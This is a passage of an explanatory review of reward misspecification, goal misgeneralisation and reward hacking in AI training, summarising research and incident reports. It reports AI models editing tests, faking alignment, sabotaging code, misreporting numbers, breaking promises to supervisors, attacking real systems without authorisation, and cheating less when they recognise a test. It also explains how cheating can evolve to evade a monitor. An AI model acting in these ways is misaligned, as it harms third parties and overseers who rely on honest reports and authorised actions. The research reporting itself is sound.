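Many of the models could still do the mathematics. After the training on A, a second language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B had reasoned to the correct answer and then chosen a wrong option on about 66% of questions. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19%. By either measure, the test score understated the model's mathematical ability.

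The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in areas such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. In another test, it chose between a harmful option and honest work. It picked the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Although this test used only one prompt, swapping the options shows that the model was following the letter rather than the content.

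Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. Some recovered almost completely, but two of the three trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Retraining can therefore correct the behaviour on the training task but not elsewhere.

Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly avoided the shortcut, possibly because a model that solves a problem on every attempt has an advantage of zero on each, so training doesn't push it towards A. But size didn't reliably prevent the shortcut, since Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time. The first stage of training may also have encouraged it, because the models had to answer with only a letter and had no room to reason. The models are all small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur in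 language models but not how common it is in the leading ones.

Training can also teach a model to behave well only where it recognises the training setting. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that saw identical questions under two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning under either tag reduced its performance under the other to zero. The researchers had first trained the model to imitate a mixture of policies, and reinforcement learning then selected among them. They accept that this setup may not resemble natural failures.

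A grader can create the same ambiguity. Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a person rewards its judgements. It could learn to report the truth or to predict what the person will say. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a model may learn to predict the person even if the person's evaluations are always correct during training. The two policies would differ on code written to fool the person.

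*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, using 66 values that developers want models to have. The model's internal activity when it applied a value predicted these changes significantly better than a written description of the value did. A developer therefore can't rely on a value's wording to foresee what else training on it will change.

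### Treating a written reward as evidence

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right. A designer can also write a reward that works in training but leaves out something that matters elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward has no penalty for lava. The robot later comes across lava and drives into it.

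Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there, by the designer's own standards. The robot can then work backwards from the written reward to the rewards the designer might really have had in mind:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The symbols have the following meanings:

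- w̃ is the set of weights that the designer wrote, such as −1 for each square of grass, and M is the training environment.
- w is a candidate for the true weights, and P(w) is its probability before the robot sees the written reward.
- φ̃ counts how much of each terrain a robot following w̃ would cross in training, so w·φ̃ is the candidate's score for that behaviour.
- β indicates how good the designer is at choosing rewards.
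- Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward that the designer could have written.

A candidate therefore becomes more likely if it scores the resulting behaviour highly compared with what other written rewards would have produced.

For example, suppose the engineer chooses between a reward that penalises grass and one that favours it. In training, the first leads to a path without grass and the second to a path with two squares of it. She chooses the first. Before seeing her choice, the robot assigns equal probability to her true weight for grass being −1 or +1. With β at 1, she would choose the first reward with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.88 if her true weight were −1, and e⁰/(e⁰ + e²) = 0.12 if it were +1. The robot therefore raises its probability that she dislikes grass to 88%. With β at 3, it would raise it to 99.8%.

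Lava is different because no training path crosses it, so the robot would have behaved the same way whatever weight she wrote for lava. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10, each still has a probability of one third afterwards, however large β is.

Now suppose that each step costs 1, and that the robot can take 5 steps across one square of lava or 9 steps around it:

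| True weight of lava | Across | Around |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

A robot that knows it is uncertain about the reward still crosses the lava if it maximises the average reward over the possibilities. It also needs to plan cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

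In the simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that maximised the reward as written. The method also helped when lava matched the target on one sensor and grass on another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot went to a target that matched on both. The task was much harder when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could misclassify lava as a target.

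The method has several weaknesses:

- A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. If the new terrain were worth +10, going around it would cost the robot 14.
- The robot must know which environment the designer had in mind and have a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one.
- The researchers assume that rewards are weighted sums and that the designer's errors follow a simple random pattern, whereas people may make the same mistake repeatedly.
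- The robot has to solve many planning problems to make the inference, which is slow in complex environments.

Inverse reward design can also discard useful information. In CoinRun, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall lead to the same behaviour in training. A robot using this method would therefore treat the two rewards as equally likely to be the intended one, even though the designer specified the coin.

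Using more training environments provides more evidence about the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and then infers one true reward from all of them. If one of those environments contains lava, the robot can learn about lava from it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the true reward can come from a different set of functions than the written ones, so a designer can write a simple reward even if what they want is more complicated.

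### When the system changes its users

A system can also change its own environment. Suppose a news site rewards its recommender for correctly predicting what users will click. The recommender is right 90% of the time for half of the users and 60% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. That accuracy rises to 80% if the recommender learns to predict the second group correctly 70% of the time, but to 90% if it drives that group away.

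A recommender trained on a fixed record of past users can't drive people away, because its recommendations don't affect who comes next. If the training environment instead contains users who can leave or change their tastes, the same reward function favours causing these changes. Whether the recommender is rewarded for manipulating users therefore depends on whether the designer models them as fixed or changeable.

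*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. Such changes can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents a crash. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. For example, a recommender that considers only the next click has no reason to change a user's tastes for later benefit.

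They built a small test in which an agent can "cooperate" or "defect", and its reward also depends on what it did in the previous step:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should always defect, and it learned to do so under ordinary training with a policy gradient method.

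Adding population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the result. An agent that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier actions, so it is more likely to be among the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward function and the discount factor were unchanged.

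Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without a population, as in three of the five runs shown. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperation looks better than it should.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each recommendation made a user more interested in the topic, and users came back more often the more they liked what they saw. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

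Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well for the recommender. The recommender experiment shows that the way developers select systems can reward changes in users. It doesn't show how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation. For example, a company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best figures could favour one that changes its users, even if each was trained only to predict the next click.

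### Told that the internet was a simulation

In the cases so far, the environment changed in ways that nobody described to the agent. In the three cybersecurity incidents mentioned earlier, Anthropic's models were falsely told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers those incidents and a fourth of the same kind, discovered later. Each model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional scenario, and the prompts didn't specify which systems it was allowed to touch. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

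The models seemed to hold different beliefs about where they were:

| Model | Apparent belief | Evidence of poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Judged 79% of the same evidence to be real when it saw each piece alone |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy | Judged 66% of the evidence to be real when it saw each piece alone, but only 31% during the run |
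| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company taking part in the exercise | Always conceded that it lacked permission when asked who had given it |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | Considered that they might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model released malicious software on the public internet, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July, Anthropic said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

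To test this, researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real at one point in the run, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took the harmful step about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. When a message stated that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan every time, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated system where it could carry out the plan.

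Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only viewed things without changing them. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The internal model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a faulty command prevented it.

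Anthropic suggests that its models may conclude too readily that they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulated. This would resemble CoinRun, because a model that avoids harm could earn the same reward in simulated training as one that avoids harm only when it thinks the systems are real, unless the grader penalises reckless actions in simulation.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless actions in training by saying that the environment was simulated, but only in about 0.025% of episodes, and the rate fell as training went on. Anthropic found no single root cause, but says it was probably a mistake to leave out a few environments that rewarded a model for stopping when a task was impossible. A version trained with more such environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased),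 compared with 4.1 for the released model.

There may also have been other incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other incidents of similar severity, but an automated search can miss cases that leave unusual traces.

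What the models believed is harder to establish. Their written reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. Tools for interpreting their internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. Anthropic was also investigating its own models. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a different, more limited METR review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

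Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they described the environment in their reasoning as simulated, which it was, so the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

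## What does a model learn from an environment that rewards cheating?

A model that is rewarded for editing the tests in an impossible coding task becomes more likely to edit them in that task. It may also learn to edit tests wherever it can reach them, or to do whatever it expects will raise its score. The model would get the same reward during training for any of these behaviors. A habit tied to one kind of test file does little harm elsewhere, but a general drive to score well could affect almost any task.

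### Does cheating spread beyond the flawed task?

The best-known experiment on this question is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a model that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. They taught it about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked.

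The model learned to cheat, as expected. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that in other settings it would also pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with people who had malicious plans, and try to sabotage code, although the coding environments had rewarded none of this. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent.

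The researchers had told the model about the cheats, so their experiment is better evidence of what can follow once a model learns to cheat than of how often a model would discover the cheats by itself.

Other experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples instead of rewarding its own attempts. According to *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models that had imitated fairly harmless cheating also cheated more in tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The models' awareness that they were being tested may have contributed to this result.

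How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning. In their fine-tuning experiments, a tendency to cheat carried over to other coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models. A result from one family of models may not hold for another.

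*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* raises a difficulty with all experiments that deliberately train a badly behaved model to learn about dangerous future systems. Researchers have no such system to compare the model with, whereas a biologist who studies a disease in mice can compare the mice with human patients.

### Which traits does a reward strengthen?

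Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. So far, researchers have mostly debated these pressures in words. Measurements would let them test their arguments and help developers address the cause of a harmful trait.

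A simple calculation illustrates what a training pressure is. It isn't Apollo's equation, but follows from an idealised version of group relative policy optimisation in which each possible attempt becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage. Let p be the share of attempts that have some trait, such as editing the tests. After one update, the share changes by

Δp = η p(1 − p)(r_with − r_without)

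Here η is the step size, r_with is the average reward of attempts that have the trait, and r_without is the average reward of the rest. The trait becomes more common if attempts that have it get more reward on average, even if the trait doesn't cause the difference.

Suppose the model edits the tests in 10% of its attempts and η is 0.5:

| Environment | Average reward with editing | Average reward without | Change in share of attempts that edit |
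|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, editable tests | 0.9 | 0.3 | +2.7 points |
| Impossible task, editable tests | 0.9 | 0 | +4.1 points |
| Easy task, editable tests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hard task, protected tests | 0 | 0.3 | −1.4 points |

The factor p(1 − p) makes a rare trait spread slowly at first. On the hard task with editable tests, a cheat that appears in 1% of attempts gains 0.3 points in one update, while one that appears in half of them gains 7.5. A developer who checks only occasionally may therefore see almost no cheating at one check and a great deal at the next.

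The calculation assumes that training can adjust the probability of each attempt separately. In a real network, however, all the attempts depend on the same weights, so making one more likely can also make similar behaviour more likely in tasks that the model has never seen. Cheating could spread beyond the flawed task in this way.

### Why does permission change the lesson?

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but telling it this largely prevented the cheating from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

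The prompt changes which traits accompany the rewarded action, even though the reward was the same either way. Suppose the model is told in one prompt to solve the problem properly, and in another that it may pass the tests by any means. Under each prompt, one attempt in eight passes by editing the tests, and the other seven fail.

When the prompt asks for a proper solution, the successful attempt also disobeys the user. Attempts that disobey earn an average reward of 1 and those that obey earn 0, so training strengthens disobedience along with test editing. When the prompt permits editing the tests, none of the eight attempts disobeys, so p is zero for disobedience and the update doesn't strengthen it. The model can still learn to edit tests when it has permission, but that matters less in deployment because users rarely give it.

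*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training may reinforce whatever motive was active when the model produced a rewarded output. A motive here is a high-level feature inside the model that shapes many of its outputs, and the term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. Rewards can only affect motives that occur during training, so a prompt that brings out a different motive can change what the model learns.

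*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Inoculation prompting also leaves the model able and willing to cheat when a prompt appears to allow it. Repairing the environment is better when the developer can do so.

### Eighty hackable environments

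In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on what would happen if it did not filter and repair environments. It trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments. Its monitors had detected models cheating in some of them during earlier training runs, and its reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the others.

The researchers then tested the model in a range of evaluations, including simulations based partly on recent cybersecurity incidents. A second language model simulated the results of every action, so none affected a real system. In these simulations, the model would take seriously harmful and unauthorised actions when they helped it get a high score. The same model before this training and several publicly available Anthropic models all behaved better in the cybersecurity simulations.

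The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the two models differ only in the extra training. The released models also differ in other ways, including how much alignment training they received, and Anthropic found that such training can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking. But even the comparison with the earlier version doesn't separate the effect of the environments' flaws from the effect of more practice at completing tasks. Training another copy of the earlier model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects.

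Anthropic concludes that a substantial amount of cheating in training can make a model willing to carry out long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task. It thinks flawed environments contributed to the incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, but calls this a hypothesis. It says cheating in training is not the only cause of those incidents or of misalignment in general. The experiment used only environments with known flaws, whereas Anthropic's audit had flagged a little over a tenth of its production environments.

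In Anthropic's longer research post on the experiment, making a task impossible raised the model's rate of cheating from 37% to 97%. When there were no signs of a grader or a score, the model behaved much as it had before the training. Its score on an automated audit of general alignment even improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20 (lower is better). An audit that never gives the model a score to pursue could therefore miss the problem.

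The model mostly pursued reward within the current episode and did little to gain more of it later. When asked to judge its own work from outside the task, it correctly labelled its cheating as cheating, even though it could have given itself a high score. Both findings are reasons to doubt that training gave it a lasting plan to acquire reward. They don't show that the model is safe to use, because a single episode can be long enough for it to do serious damage.

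### Do models come to seek reward?

The model trained on 80 environments seemed to be trying to satisfy a grader, but it could instead have learned habits that happen to do so. To tell which, researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had believed that the grader rewarded something else.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a test of this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model acts just like one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers create a conflict between the two:

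1. They make two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy gets documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might treat them as false or identify the prompt as a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code to match the users' stated preferences.

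They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
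|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's, so a model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The gaps are more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level. Reading so much about honesty may have made that version more honest in general.

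The researchers found a similar trend for trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so late versions weren't simply more easily influenced by documents.

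Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

The model's written reasoning provides evidence separate from the behaviour these experiments measure. In the researchers' targeted evaluations, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they acted on the grader's preference without mentioning it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before alignment training, responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about the environment's real purpose. It sometimes reasoned about what the designers would want it to think they wanted.

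The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find it. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo 3 may be too weak, or may have had too little of this training, to show the effect. But the result suggests that this training doesn't by itself produce a reward-seeker.

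*Physics of RL* offers one possible reason for such differences: it hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one kind of test earns a reward only where that test appears, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can help in every environment. In the essay's simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

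This would be a problem for developers. In CoinRun, agents that ran to the wall lost reward when training was varied, but a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards doesn't lose any reward when the environments become more varied.

### Habits, goals and settings that look like tests

If Alex Turner's view in "Reward is not the optimization target" is right, a model that cheats has learned habits, such as editing failing tests, rather than the goal of getting reward. Such habits shouldn't change much when the model reads documents about what graders prefer.

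The late version of o3 changed a great deal, so habits alone can't explain its behaviour. Turner could still be right that it doesn't value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it pursues the grader's approval for any purpose, including avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and their test can't distinguish between these purposes.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* regards reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and a model that pursues it can do well in training without roundabout reasoning. But the same can be true of related goals, which Redwood groups as "fitness-seeking". Models with these goals might all do well in training and then behave differently in deployment, so even good evidence that a model cares about its grader leaves much of its behaviour then uncertain.

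Habits explain other cases better. One may be the model that learned to list trains in puzzles when Helff and colleagues trained it with the Olmo 3 method. Given vigji's result, a model like this could plausibly learn the shortcut without thinking about its grader, although the two experiments used different tasks. The notes that Claude Mythos Preview left for "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer also look like a habit, but a model that wrongly expected a reviewer would write them too.

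Alternatively, the bad behaviour may occur only in settings that resemble tests or training. This fits both the model trained on 80 environments, which behaved normally until there was a score to pursue, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that safety training worked in conversations but not in agentic tasks. It is also compatible with reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues treat as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might rely on what satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when coding.

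A model that cheats only in settings that resemble training may still cheat in real work, because developers build training environments to resemble real work. A company that deploys an agent may also test the agent's code or use a program to monitor it, and the agent could treat either as a grader. If a reward-seeking model believes nobody is checking, it has no grader's approval to pursue, and it's unclear what it will do.

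### Should developers catch cheating or remove the flaws?

Some commentators argue that developers don't need to remove every flaw in an environment. If a monitor catches and punishes most attempts to cheat, and the model can't tell which attempts would go undetected, cheating doesn't increase its reward on average. They compare this to policing, which can deter crime without making every crime impossible. They also suggest that the monitor investigate suspicious cases and set traps in environments where models have cheated before.

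The selection formula gives the share of cheats the monitor must catch to make cheating less common. Suppose that cheating always passes the tests, that honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and that the monitor never accuses an honest attempt. If a caught cheat scores 0, the monitor must catch more than 70% of cheats. If it scores −1, the monitor must catch more than 35%. On an impossible task, honest attempts always score 0, so scoring caught cheats 0 can never make cheating less common, but scoring them −1 does once the monitor catches more than half.

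A penalty for cheating can change what a model learns from an impossible task. A developer who only withholds the reward has to catch every case to remove the incentive to cheat. Heavier penalties reduce the number of cases the monitor must catch, but they also make each false accusation more damaging to honest behaviour.

But these figures hold only if the monitor is equally likely to catch every kind of cheating. Suppose it catches 90% of obvious cheats and none of the subtle ones, with the same penalty of 1. Obvious cheats then score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, honest attempts 0.3, and subtle cheats 1. Training removes the obvious cheats and strengthens the subtle ones, so the monitor detects less and less cheating while the model learns to cheat undetected.

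*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, including Turner, 2026) avoids penalties for this reason, warning that a monitor that works well early in training may miss cheating later. In its alternative, GRAFT, the monitor still flags cheating, but the training program confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Deleting them could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The method has been tested only on small models with simple monitors.

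Deterrence also has a problem that better detection wouldn't solve. A model that never cheats in training may be honest, or it may cheat only when it expects to benefit. If punishment works perfectly, both kinds of model get the same reward. Højmark and colleagues note that training against bad behaviour might only teach a reward-seeker what the grader penalises, without changing its underlying preferences.

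Removing a flaw has a similar limitation. In an environment where no agent can cheat, one that would cheat if it could earns the same reward as an honest one. But removing the flaw does prevent training from rewarding the cheat. The deterrence argument is strongest for flaws that developers haven't found, because they can't repair those flaws but may still notice the cheating. Once developers know about a flaw, they have little reason to leave it in place and rely on a monitor.

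### How often do released models cheat?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests that gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

More recent models from some companies cheat much less in tests. The best public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

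The benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others from the same benchmark in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

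| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. The differences in rates are far too large to come from chance alone, so training a capable model doesn't inevitably make it cheat often. We can't tell from these differences which change in training lowered the rates, because companies can repair environments, add monitors and do more alignment training all at once.

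Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model with a low figure may still cheat often in a particular scenario. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, both had a rate of 4.1%.

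In a further experiment, peralice added a line to the prompt of an environment that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without being told, that may partly explain its low cheating rates. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

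Some of the remaining cheating was also hard to spot. Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code, and the differences materially changed what its solutions did. But when peralice first read the transcripts that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader seem mistaken.

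## How can designers check what an environment rewards before training on it?

Designers mostly find out what a reward encourages by training an agent on it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, changed the reward and trained again. This exposes obvious mistakes, but it tests a reward only with the algorithm, settings and environments the designer tried.

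### How experts design rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, design rewards for a simple game. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants had about an hour to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and to choose a learning algorithm and its settings.

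A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards to guide the agent. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the final reward failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

The main cause was that participants judged each situation by itself, as 83% of them did at some point. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), that being both was worst (−1), and that hunger alone (0.3) was better than thirst alone (−0.35). This is a sensible ranking of moments, but the algorithm adds the rewards up. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids that the study used. A trip that goes well then earns:

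- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food
- about 10 for ten steps of eating before thirst returns
- −9 on the way back, when the agent is both hungry and thirsty

The trip earns a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. Staying at the water for that long earns about 4.8, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. Most trips earn even less because thirst returns before the agent reaches the food, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

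Another participant's reward worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. Their positions were random in each training run, so a designer who happened to get only adjacent corners would not have seen the problem.

Many participants also fitted their reward too closely to one learning setup. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded an earlier reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is loose, but a larger test without people supports the finding. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). With one of these rewards,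 agents were not hungry for about 12,600 training steps at 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8.

The study covers one game and a short session, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects. But real tasks are usually harder to specify than this one. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then judge the trained agent by the first version and write the second using reward shaping that doesn't change the best policy.

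### Eight checks on a driving reward

Designers can spot some mistakes before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to rewards from 19 papers, ten of which it examines in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
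|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| Order of outcomes | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Risk | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | A trained agent does something undesirable that the reward encourages |
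| Missing outcomes | Something people care about, such as passenger comfort, has no effect on the reward |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until an agent performed well |
| Incomplete description | The discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode is missing |

To check the order of outcomes, Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Now take the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA, an open driving simulator. At each step it is

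metres of progress + 0.05 × change in speed in km/h − 0.00002 × change in collision damage − 2 × change in overlap with the pavement − 2 × change in overlap with the other lane

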